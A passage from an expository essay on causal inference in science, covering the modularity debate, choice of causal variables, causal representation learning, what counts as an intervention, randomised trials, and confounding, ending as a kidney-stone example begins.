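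The central version is harder to judge. It certainly fits some of the most admired episodes in science, and one experiment with barometers matches the picture of discovery in premise 4 especially well. Evangelista Torricelli had found that mercury in an upturned glass tube falls to a certain height and stays there, and he attributed this to the weight of the air pressing on the mercury in the dish below. Some Aristotelians preferred other explanations, such as an invisible string that held the mercury up. Blaise Pascal persuaded his brother-in-law to carry a barometer up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, while a second barometer stayed at the bottom. Glymour recounts that the mercury fell as the party climbed and returned to its original level when they came down. The climb changed how much air lay above the first barometer, and the second was meant to show whether the mercury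 would have fallen anyway. The experimenters did not allow for the cold at the summit, though Pascal wrote to his brother-in-law about the problem.

Medicine, experimental biology and the social sciences contain many discoveries of this kind, so the central version is plausible for these fields. Pearl made the claim for roughly these fields in 2009. It is much less plausible for fundamental physics, and not at all plausible for mathematics. Whether it holds for science as a whole depends on how much weight each field is given, and none of the writers who make the claim proposes a way to decide that.

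The modest version of the argument is safe, and the cases above support a slightly stronger one. To establish a result by experiment, scientists must know what their instruments respond to and exclude other causes of what they see, even if the result is a symmetry, a constant or a new kind of particle. An automated scientist that works with physical apparatus will therefore need causal reasoning even for problems that do not look causal, though one that only proves theorems may not. The *CausalGame* paper needs only the modest version, because a structural causal model generates everything that happens in its games, which makes finding the hidden mechanism the right goal by design. For the same reason, an agent's score in those games is only weak evidence of how well it would find a proof or a conservation law.

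## Causal mechanisms and the choice of variables

In a structural causal model, a single equation represents each causal mechanism, but biologists usually use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts that work together. A scientist can know the equation very well without knowing anything about the parts.

### Equations and working parts

Not every true equation represents a mechanism. The equation must also be autonomous (many philosophers say modular), so that one can change it without changing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an algebraic example, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that the grass on an island depends on the rain, and that the number of rabbits depends on both, because rabbits eat grass and rain floods their burrows:

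- grass = 2 × rain + U
- rabbits = 3 × grass − rain + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives rabbits = 5 × rain + (3U + V). This is as true as the original rabbit equation, and both fit records of the undisturbed island equally well. Suppose somebody brings in sheep, so that each unit of rain yields only one unit of grass. The original rabbit equation still holds, but the 5 in the substituted equation becomes a 2. The substituted equation is not autonomous, because it contains part of the grass mechanism.

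Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, quotes the best-known definition of a mechanism as a set of working parts, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000. On their definition, mechanisms are "entities and activities" organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. Woodward's biological example shows how little of this a correct causal graph may contain. The bacterium *E. coli* produces enzymes for digesting lactose when there is lactose around, so the graph is

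lactose → enzymes

An experimenter can confirm the arrow from lactose to the enzymes by adding lactose to one dish of bacteria and not to another. But the graph does not show how lactose increases enzyme production. A product of lactose might switch on the genes for the enzymes directly (positive control), or it might remove something that was keeping those genes off (negative control).

François Jacob and Jacques Monod concluded that the control is negative. A regulatory gene makes a repressor, which sits on a stretch of DNA called the operator and blocks the copying of the enzyme genes. When there is lactose, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it. Mutants provide the evidence. Bacteria with a broken regulatory gene make the enzymes even without lactose, which would be unexpected if lactose had to switch the genes on. Other bacteria lack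 working copies of both the regulatory gene and the gene for one of the enzymes. When they receive both, they make the enzyme for a while and then stop, apparently because the repressor takes time to build up.

A longer graph captures much of this:

lactose → allolactose → active repressor → copying of the genes → enzymes

Woodward thinks a model of a mechanism should describe parts that can be changed separately and whose behaviour follows rules that hold under at least some interventions. He prefers this to the approach of Machamer and his co-authors, who list basic activities for each field, because the overall relationship between allolactose and enzyme production does not fit any activity on the list. Allolactose works by disabling something that was preventing production, and there is no obvious transfer of energy from it to the enzymes.

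The longer graph still does not show how the parts are arranged, for example that an operator controls only genes on its own piece of DNA. More seriously, nobody could have drawn the graph before somebody thought of a repressor.

### The dispute over modularity

Whether the mechanisms of real systems can be changed one at a time is controversial. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that often they cannot. Her main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever, and the lever pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. The lever's movement clearly causes the rack's movement. But the two are bolted together, so in a working toaster the rack has no separate cause that an experimenter could use to move it without moving the lever.

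Cartwright thinks that counting the bolts as that cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of this design. She adds that if modularity were part of what causation means, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused. If engineers sealed a bomb so well that no one could disturb one step without disturbing them all, a defender of modularity would have to say that the steps inside do not cause one another.

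Cartwright suspects that people believe in modularity partly because modular systems are so convenient to experiment on, but this advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose that a treatment raises x by b units, each unit of x raises the outcome by c, and the treatment also adds B to the outcome by other routes. The outcome then rises by bc + B, so an experimenter who knows b and B can work out c, whether or not B is zero. In drug trials, for example, the experience of treatment can help patients whatever is in the pill. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill, which makes this extra effect about the same in both groups without eliminating it.

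Cartwright's chief opponents, Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, defended the causal Markov condition in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999). The product formula for the joint distribution follows from this condition. They argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the condition. Roughly, if we hold the direct causes of X fixed, anything that still makes X vary must be peculiar to X, so it acts like an intervention on X. If some other variable still varies along with X, then X must be a cause of it. So X is independent of everything it does not cause, given its direct causes, as the condition requires. The argument relies on modularity when it assumes that X has its own source of variation.

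Cartwright's usual counterexample to the causal Markov condition is a process that produces a chemical only 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it does. Given that the process ran, the chemical and the pollutant are still perfectly correlated, though neither causes the other. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) admitted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument. They reconstructed it and doubted that chancy by-products typically violate the condition. A companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), argued that such violations conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof was invalid. She also objected that its premise concerns whether a relation that passes a certain test is causal,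 not whether causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

Cartwright's 2001 paper discusses another of Hausman's defences, that the cause we name is rarely the complete cause and that two effects of the same lever will usually differ in what else can help or disturb them. Cartwright answers that a disturbance such as a loose bolt tends to break the connection altogether, whereas an experimenter needs something that moves the rack by a chosen amount.

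Woodward's version of modularity requires only that separate changes be possible in principle. If changing one part always changed another, he would conclude that we had divided the system in the wrong places. On this view, we might treat the lever and the rack as one part. That seems a sensible way to model a toaster, but it makes modularity harder to refute, since we can blame any failure on the choice of parts.

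Pearl thinks the objection misunderstands the mathematics, because intervening on a variable means overriding its equation, and the parameters can stay as they are. *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (Pearl, 2007) responds to another of Cartwright's examples, a carburettor in which the shape of one chamber fixes several causal relations at once, so that no one can redesign the chamber to change just one of them. Pearl compares this to two falling bodies, whose accelerations are a₁ = g and a₂ = g. Nobody can change g in only one of these equations, but anyone can catch the first body, which makes a₁ = 0 and leaves the second falling. Similarly, a flow regulator would fix the flow of petrol without changing the chamber's shape.

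This answers the carburettor example, but it does not show that somebody can override every equation in every system. Pearl does not claim that this is possible, because he regards overriding an equation as a symbolic operation. No law can simply stop people smoking, but researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and may be able to estimate it from feasible experiments. Cartwright's practical warning still holds, since real policies usually change several things at once and a prediction has to allow for all of them. Pearl would say that his calculus is meant for such cases. Both can be right, provided that researchers check modularity for each system instead of treating it as a law of causation.

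### Total cholesterol

Choosing the wrong variables to describe a system can cause problems even in a randomised trial. Spirtes and Scheines show this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. (In practice, most drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart disease.) Researchers who do not know about the two kinds measure only total cholesterol. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, which gives the following table.

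| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Over the whole population, the probability of heart disease is 0.484. Two different treatments could set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. One that makes HDL high and LDL low would reduce the probability to 0.1, while one that makes HDL low and LDL high would raise it to 0.8, so do(total cholesterol = medium) has no definite effect on heart disease. Observational data do not resolve this. People with medium cholesterol have heart disease with probability (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61, which is just the average of the two risks weighted by how common each combination of HDL and LDL is.

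This is not confounding, because HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol, not outside causes of both total cholesterol and heart disease. Randomisation therefore doesn't remove the problem. A trial of one drug would produce a single number, and would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to give the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

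They then change the last column to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The two ways of reaching medium cholesterol now carry the same risk, so setting total cholesterol to medium gives heart disease with probability 0.3 whichever way it is done. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and setting total cholesterol still has no definite effect on that disease. Whether a variable is a good choice can therefore depend on which effect is being studied.

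The second version also creates a difficulty for algorithms that infer graphs from data. Once we know someone's total cholesterol, learning their HDL doesn't change our estimate of their risk of heart disease. This independence holds only because two of the probabilities happen to be equal. The standard faithfulness assumption rules out such independences, so it excludes exactly the case in which total cholesterol would be a useful variable, and Spirtes and Scheines have to modify it.

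### Criteria for good variables

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and tries to explain why. Several of his criteria come from the idea of an intervention. It should be clear what setting a variable would involve, and setting it should have unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol fails the second requirement in the first version of the example. It should also be possible to set the variables in any combination. This rules out a model that treats HDL, LDL and total cholesterol as three separate causes, since nobody can change the total while holding HDL and LDL fixed. Other things being equal, Woodward also prefers variables whose relationships are stable across circumstances and can be represented with few causal arrows.

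Woodward adds a criterion, proportionality, for how detailed a variable should be. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a crimson one. "Red or not" is the better variable because it includes all and only the distinctions that affect the pecking. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's later work, asks whether the theory ever recommends discarding even distinctions that make a small difference, as a compressed photograph discards some detail.

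These criteria help to compare variables that somebody has already proposed, but scientists also choose variables for other reasons. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* emphasises what scientists can measure and what their modelling techniques can handle, which it calls the "tyranny of availability". Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds that an intervention must be a suitable way to identify the effect we want to know about, and that its suitability depends on the question as well as the variable.

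### Building variables out of finer ones

A computer can apply some of these criteria to raw data. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona introduced a method for this, causal feature learning, in 2015. The raw data might be the pixels of an image, and the effect somebody's behaviour. The method aims to group all images that would influence the behaviour in the same way if an experimenter showed them to the person. Each group then becomes one value of a new variable.

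In one of their examples, a horizontal bar in the image causes the behaviour, while a vertical bar is merely correlated with it, because the vertical bar and the behaviour have a hidden common cause. Grouping the images by what they predict about the behaviour gives four classes, one for each combination of bars, and grouping them by their effect on it gives two, with and without the horizontal bar. Chalupka and his co-authors prove that, in almost all cases, one can get the causal classes by merging predictive ones. An experimenter can therefore learn the predictive classes from observational data, test one image from each, and merge the classes that have the same effect.

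In the first cholesterol table, all four combinations of HDL and LDL carry different risks, so this method would keep them separate and never produce total cholesterol. In the second, it would merge the two middle rows, leaving three values that correspond to low, medium and high total cholesterol.

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues gave an influential definition in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined it in 2019. The definition uses a rule for translating detailed states into coarse ones, such as the rule that turns HDL and LDL into total cholesterol. The coarse model is a good summary if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. This fails for the first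 cholesterol table, where one coarse intervention corresponds to two detailed ones with different results. Whether a summary is good also depends on which interventions are allowed. If the only available diet always changed HDL and LDL in the same way, doctors could rely on total cholesterol, but a new diet that changed them differently could make their predictions wrong.

### Recovering hidden variables

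Causal representation learning is more ambitious because it must also find meaningful variables. Given only a camera's pixels, for example, the task is to recover the positions of the objects that produced them and the causal graph that connects those positions. This is impossible without further assumptions. Let A and B be hidden, independent variables with the same normal distribution. Their sum and difference are also independent and normally distributed, so someone who sees only sensor readings that depend on A and B cannot tell whether the hidden variables are A and B or their sum and difference.

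Interventions help to choose between the two descriptions. If an intervention triples the standard deviation of A and leaves B alone, the sum and difference acquire a correlation of 0.8. Only one thing has changed in terms of A and B, whereas the description in terms of the sum and difference needs several changes at once. One intervention doesn't settle everything, so much of the theory is about how many are needed. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that if all the relations are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

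Even a successful method does not recover the hidden variables exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the best result one can usually hope for as

learned variable j = ψⱼ(true variable π(j))

where π shuffles the labels and ψⱼ is some invertible function. The algorithm might recover a temperature, for example, but with no name and on an unfamiliar scale. A weaker result separates only blocks of variables, so that the position of an object comes out as one unit and its coordinates stay mixed together.

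Recent work reduces what the experimenter has to do. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) replaces interventions on single variables with data from environments whose hidden mechanisms differ enough. It recovers the whole graph, but each learned variable may be mixed with some of its direct causes. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, about log d environments are enough for d hidden variables if each environment disturbs several of them, even if nobody knows which. The intuition is that ten environments can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so each of a thousand variables could be disturbed in a different combination of them. No method could do much better, because about log d interventions are necessary even when all the variables are visible.

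The guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to check when the variables are hidden. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a result that requires rich variation between contexts and one reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. More generally, the review concludes that changes across environments identify hidden variables only if the model restricts what may change. Much of the theory also assumes unlimited data, as *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) acknowledges of its own results, although *Beyond identifiability* treats finite samples.

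*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest the variables. Its system, COAT, might start with customers' ratings of a product and their written reviews. The language model proposes factors that could matter and assigns each review a value for each factor. A statistical algorithm then checks which factors help to explain the ratings, and picks out the reviews whose ratings they explain badly. The language model uses these reviews to propose new factors, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the variables of causal representation learning, these come with names, but they are likely to be ones that people already have words for.

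### Is inventing variables the hard part?

Hempel objected to discovery algorithms on the grounds that theories introduce new concepts, and his objection also applies to the causal account of discovery. If the hard part of discovery is thinking of genes, or seeing that cholesterol comes in two kinds, then causal inference starts only after that part is done. King surveys programs from the 1970s and 1980s, such as AM and EURISKO, that tried to generate new concepts, and considers it still unresolved how a machine could invent concepts its designers did not specify.

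The basic theory takes a list of variables as given, so the objection is right on that point. Records of total cholesterol and heart disease alone would never show that there are two kinds of cholesterol. Causal representation learning does not fully answer the objection, because the researcher still has to choose the sensors and assume a good deal about the hidden system.

Causal mechanisms can be hard to work out even when the variables are given. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests programs on 15 large artificial datasets, each with 53 to 65 named variables, in which the researchers had planted a total of 351 causal mechanisms. The best program, an agent built on a language model, recovered 51% of the mechanisms, and 47% of the distinct hypotheses it proposed were correct. Most of its failures came after it had found a relevant variable, when it still had to work out the form of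 the relationship or the conditions under which it held. Because the variables were supplied, these datasets do not test whether a program could invent one like "gene".

Causal inference can also help scientists invent variables. If two ways of setting a variable to the same value have different effects, the variable probably needs splitting, and an experimenter can discover this without knowing what the pieces are. Scientists introduced the repressor in *E. coli*, for example, as a variable because of what it did. Jacob and Monod inferred it from the behaviour of mutants and described its role in 1961, when they thought it might be made of RNA. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it five years later and found that it was a protein.

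## What counts as an intervention

The mutants that led Jacob and Monod to the repressor were informative because each mutation disabled one part of the cell and, as far as anyone could tell, left the rest unchanged. Many manipulations don't isolate the effect of one change so well. Giving patients a new pill also gives them hope, and a doctor who decides who gets the pill may pick the healthiest patients, so their recovery would not show that the pill cured them.

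In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward sets out what a manipulation must be like for this inference to work. Let X be the suspected cause, Y the suspected effect, and I whatever the experimenter does to change X, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug. I is suitable for testing whether X causes Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. At some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
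3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route which does not go through X.

Because the conditions mention Y, a manipulation can be suitable for one outcome and unsuitable for another. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, give the example of treating depression with a drug to see whether patients sleep better. If the drug also makes people drowsy, better sleep would not show that relieving depression reduces insomnia, though the drug might still be suitable for testing an outcome that drowsiness does not affect.

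### Experiments that break the conditions

Sometimes the intervention I hardly changes X, usually because people do not follow instructions. The VOICE trial assigned about 5,000 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe to take either a drug that can prevent HIV infection or a placebo, and none of the drugs appeared to work. But blood tests detected the drug in 30% or less of the samples from women who were supposed to be using it. The trial therefore showed very little about what the drugs do for women who take them.

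Experiments with money tend to break the condition that I overrides X's other causes. In an American study of guaranteed income, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. The payments raised people's incomes, but those incomes still depended on their jobs. Baumgartner and Drouet consider this condition the least important of the four, because researchers can still learn a great deal from an experiment that breaks only this one.

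The problem is more serious when I affects Y by another route. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright mention a large trial of hormone replacement therapy in which nearly half of the women on hormones worked out from side effects what they were taking, compared with only a small percentage of those on the placebo. A woman who knows she is taking hormones may see her doctor more often or describe her symptoms differently, whatever the hormones do.

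Biologists face the same problem when a treatment affects something other than its target. Cancer researchers believed that many tumours need a gene called MELK, because tumour cells stopped growing when researchers silenced the gene or blocked its protein with a drug. In 2017 Jason Sheltzer's group disabled MELK by gene editing, and the cells grew normally. The drug still stopped their growth, so it must have been acting on something other than MELK. Gene editing can also affect more than its target, because the enzyme sometimes cuts similar DNA elsewhere. Louis Pasteur faced this problem in the nineteenth century, when he heated or filtered air to show that life does not arise spontaneously in a sterile flask. Félix Pouchet and his supporters could object that the treatment had also destroyed whatever in the air makes spontaneous generation possible.

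Letting doctors choose who gets a treatment usually violates the independence condition. In New York between 1927 and 1932, doctors decided which children to vaccinate against tuberculosis. The disease killed 0.7% of the vaccinated children and 3.3% of the others, which made the vaccine appear to prevent four deaths in five. When the organisers instead assigned alternate children to the vaccine, the death rates were 1.4% for the vaccinated children and 1.5% for the others. Apparently the doctors had mostly vaccinated the children of more cooperative parents. Austin Bradford Hill randomised the first modern medical trial, of the antibiotic streptomycin, to prevent this kind of selection.

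### What randomisation secures

Randomisation is a way to meet the condition of independence without knowing what the other causes of Y are, because nothing that affects a patient's recovery also affects how a coin lands. Deaton, who is an economist, and Cartwright use a simple equation to show how much this achieves. The outcome for patient i is

Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + γ₁xᵢ₁ + γ₂xᵢ₂ + …

where Tᵢ is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 otherwise, βᵢ is the effect of the treatment on that patient, and the x's are all the other causes. Subtracting the average outcome of the untreated patients from that of the treated ones gives

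(average β among the treated) + (S₁ − S₀)

where S₁ and S₀ are the average contributions of the other causes in the two groups. Randomisation makes S₁ − S₀ zero on average over all the ways the coins could have landed. It does not make it zero in the one trial that somebody actually runs.

Suppose 20 patients take part in a trial of a useless drug, ten in each group. Half have a mild form of the disease, from which 80% recover, and half have a severe form, from which 20% recover. There is an 18% chance that one group will contain at least seven of the ten mild cases. With a split of seven to three, the expected recovery rates are 62% and 38%, so the drug appears to raise or lower the recovery rate by 24 percentage points. With 2,000 patients, the number of mild cases in the treatment group would almost always be between 470 and 530, and the resulting difference in expected recovery rates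 would be less than 4 points.

Deaton and Cartwright credit Fisher with seeing that the real virtue of randomisation is that it lets researchers calculate how large the errors from chance imbalances between the groups are likely to be, not that it balances the groups. These calculations can still mislead when a treatment has very large effects on a few people. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of such a treatment, with an average effect of zero in the population. A standard test should find an effect by mistake 5% of the time, but it did so 14% of the time with 25 people in each group and 6% with 500. The economist Alwyn Young reanalysed 53 papers reporting economic experiments. For 30% to 40% of the individual effects that the papers called significant, he could not rule out that the treatment had no effect on anyone.

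Randomisation also does nothing to secure the other three conditions. Researchers randomised the women in both trials, but this did not stop those in the hormone trial from guessing their treatment or ensure that those in the HIV trial took theirs.

### The dispute over randomised trials

Deaton and Cartwright conclude that randomised trials deserve no special status, and that the best method depends on what researchers want to discover and what they already know. One of their examples is ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Its inventors understood the disease well, and in early use the death rate fell from 80% to 20%. They still felt obliged to run a randomised trial, in which 11 babies received ECMO and lived and one received the usual treatment and died. In a further trial, four of the ten babies on the usual treatment died and all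 nine on ECMO lived.

Several researchers replied. The epidemiologists Suzuki and VanderWeele, in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials*, argue that sufficiently large trials remove much of the worry about precision, and say they would certainly want a new drug to have been tested in one. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, credits randomised experiments with advancing a movement that has made empirical economics much more credible since the 1980s. The psychologist Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments*, is closer to the critics, and sets out the assumptions a single trial must meet to count as a "gold standard".

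Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, answer that nobody can say how large a trial must be without knowing something about the other causes. They compare an unbiased estimate to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, and so never hits the target despite being right on average. This is a fair warning about small trials, but it is not an argument against a large, blinded trial of a drug about which little is known, which is the case Suzuki and VanderWeele have in mind. ECMO was different because the investigators already knew so much.

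The critics have a stronger case when they question whether a result carries over to other people. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how much school attendance changes when governments pay parents to send their children, ranging from −8 to +38 percentage points. This wide range is not very surprising, because such payments can only work where there is a school to attend and parents do not object to education.

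If researchers know which differences between populations matter, they can correct for them. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 10 points among the young and 2 points among the old. In a trial where 80% of the patients are young, the average effect is 8.4 points. In a population where 25% are young, it should be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points. *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pearl, 2018) recommends a general theory of such corrections, which Pearl developed with Elias Bareinboim. Pearl agrees that trials have no special status, because in his view their authority comes from imitating the do-operator. But he thinks the critics have overlooked the theory, which specifies exactly what researchers must assume to combine different studies. He adds that these assumptions are often easier to defend than those of an observational study, since researchers may know how two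 populations differ even if they don't know why patients choose a treatment.

Deaton and Cartwright also recommend the theory, but they add that somebody still has to find evidence for its assumptions. In the example, the assumption is that the drug works equally well on young people in both populations. This kind of correction also fails if a treatment works differently once it is widely used. Fertiliser may raise the income of each farmer in a trial, but if every farmer uses it, the larger harvest can lower the price so much that they all earn less.

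### Hard, soft and shift interventions

The do-operator describes a hard intervention, which replaces the whole equation for a variable. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use only hard interventions. Their program learns to choose experiments that each set one variable to a number between −5 and 5. A soft intervention changes the equation but keeps the variable's usual causes in it. A shift intervention is a soft intervention that adds an amount to the variable's usual value, as the monthly payments did.

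A model of schooling and income among adults shows why the distinction matters. Measure both variables as differences from their averages, in arbitrary units, and let U and V be independent noise terms with variance 1:

- schooling = U
- income = 2 × schooling + V

Let R be a random amount chosen by the experimenter, with variance 4.

| Intervention on income | Equation for income | Correlation of income with schooling |
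|---|---|---|
| none | 2 × schooling + V | 0.89 |
| hard (income assigned at random) | R | 0 |
| soft (a tax of one half) | ½ × (2 × schooling + V) | 0.89 |
| shift (a random grant) | 2 × schooling + V + R | 0.67 |

After a hard intervention, schooling no longer influences income, so any remaining correlation would mean that income influences schooling. Suppose an analyst has the data from the random grant but believes the experimenter set people's whole incomes at random. Income has a variance of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and a covariance of 2 with schooling, so the analyst would conclude that each extra unit of income adds 2/9, or about 0.22, units of schooling. The true effect is zero, because these adults finished school before the grants began. The correct comparison is between schooling and the grant R, which are uncorrelated.

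People are unlikely to make this mistake about schooling, but it is much easier to make about two genes when a treatment reduces the activity of one without switching it off and there is no obvious order in time.

Sometimes researchers do not know which variable they have changed, as with the drug that was meant to block MELK. They can still learn from comparing the data before and after the change. Suppose that average income rises by 3 units after some event, while average schooling stays the same. In the model above, a shift in the income equation alone explains this. A model with the arrow reversed, schooling = 0.4 × income + noise, fits the data from before the event equally well. But in that model, a rise of 3 in income would add 1.2 to schooling, so the event would also have to lower schooling by exactly 1.2 to keep its average the same. If we assume that the event changed only one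 mechanism, the arrow must run from schooling to income. That assumption would be false for a drug that acts on several proteins at once.

### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The Moon's gravity causes the tides, though nobody can change it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation, Woodward points out that lack of human strength is only part of the difficulty. Any object massive enough to move the Moon would probably also pull on the oceans, and so affect the tides by a second route.

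Woodward argues that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as we can use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen if it occurred. For example, in Newton's theory, the force that raises the tides is proportional to the Moon's mass divided by the cube of its distance, so if the Moon were 10% further away, the force would be about a quarter weaker.

An intervention must involve more than putting a new number into an equation. Otherwise, as the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, one could solve the equation relating the tides to the Moon's pull for the pull, put in a different tide, and conclude that the tides cause the pull. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention be possible in some sense, though he admits that the sense is not very clear. The requirement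 gives plausible results in some difficult cases, such as that of two entangled particles. A conservation law connects their spins, so one can calculate either from the other. But no intervention on one particle would let anybody control the other, and most physicists deny that the two are causally related.

A person's sex or race raises a different problem. We know what it would mean to move the Moon, but it is not obvious what it would mean to change someone's race and nothing else about them. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin concluded in 1986 that claims about the effects of such attributes are defective or have no clear meaning. Woodward is sympathetic and suggests replacing them with claims about things that can change. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in a 2004 study by varying the names on résumés. They sent employers about 5,000 invented résumés,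 each with a randomly chosen name that was common among either white or Black Americans, and the résumés with white names received about 50% more calls. Biologists have similarly separated sex into parts that they can change. In one strain of mice, they moved the gene that starts the development of testes off the Y chromosome, which lets them vary the gonads and the sex chromosomes separately.

The résumé experiment shows that employers discriminate, but not how race affects a person's life by other routes, such as where their parents could buy a house. Pearl, who treats overriding an equation as a symbolic operation, would allow a model to include race itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a view this permissive also counts being a kitten rather than a lizard as a cause of being warm-blooded. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. For a study of discrimination,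 specifying how race affects the outcome usually matters more than settling that question.

### The charge of circularity

Woodward defines causes using interventions. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. But he defines an intervention as something that causes X and does not cause Y by another route, so his definition of a cause seems to presuppose the idea of a cause.

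In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid the circularity by starting from human action. On their theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that we all know from experience what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, before we have any general notion of cause. But a free action can be a bad experiment. For example, a doctor who freely gives patients a useless pill may still make them feel better through the placebo effect. To exclude such cases, we have to require that the action not affect the outcome by another route, and that requirement uses the notion of cause again.

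Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything else. He denies that his definition is viciously circular, because we can establish that I is an intervention on X without knowing whether X causes Y. We do need to know how I is related to X and whether I affects Y by routes that bypass X. The definition also has content, since it classifies some cases differently from rival theories. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of the death because watering would have saved the plant, whereas theories that require a cause to transfer energy or momentum to its effect do not.

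Baumgartner and Drouet accept the definition for the sake of argument but object that nobody could apply it. To establish that I causes X, we would need an intervention on I, and to establish that this was an intervention, we would need another one, and so on without end. Yet everybody agrees that a coin toss is a good way to assign a treatment. Baumgartner and Drouet infer that we must know this from some other understanding of causation, perhaps one based on probabilities and the order of events.

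It seems that not all causal knowledge can come from interventions. This matters little to experimenters, who already know a good deal about the coins they toss to assign treatments, but it does count against the definition as a complete account of what causation is. *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (Woodward, 2015) defends Woodward's theory as a contribution to methodology, not metaphysics, which will not satisfy philosophers who want to know what causes are.

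### Sciences that only observe

Cartwright objects that Woodward's theory treats one test of causation as the meaning of causation, so that nothing could be called a cause where the test is unavailable. This would be a problem for astronomers and geologists, who often cannot intervene on what they study. Woodward replies that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, and that observations can support such a claim even if nobody ever intervenes. An intervention also doesn't have to involve people, since any natural process that meets the conditions counts.

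Nobody can move the Moon to test how its distance affects the tides, but its orbit varies that distance in a way that comes close to an intervention. The Moon is on average about 363,000 km away at its nearest and about 405,000 km at its furthest, so the force that raises the tides is nearly 40% stronger at the near point. The Sun also raises tides, and in a given month it may strengthen the tide at the Moon's closest approach, but over a few years the close approaches fall at every phase of the Moon. Tide tables therefore record something much like a repeated experiment. Geologists who want to know what caused a single earthquake have no such series of repeated cases to compare. They can intervene on scale models of moving plates, but a small model may leave out causes that only matter at full size.

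## Confounding, selection and measurement error

Geologists studying an old earthquake and doctors reading old case notes both work with records that did not come from an experiment. The best-known danger in such records is confounding, which occurs when P(Y | X) differs from P(Y | do(X)) because X and Y share a cause. In the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, Hernán and Robins (2024) give the example of an investigator in the street who looks up at the sky and notes whether the next pedestrian looks up too. A loud bang overhead makes both of them look up, so they will tend to look up together even if neither influences the other.

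No statistical test on X and Y alone can reveal this. As with the barometer, two causal models can give the same probabilities for every observation but predict different results from an intervention. If pairs of people in the street usually look up together, one may be copying the other or both may be reacting to a bang, and watching more pairs will not show which.

### Kidney stones

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) counted a treatment for kidney stones as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a keyhole operation in 83%. Léon Bottou's essay *Confounding* divides the same patients by stone size.

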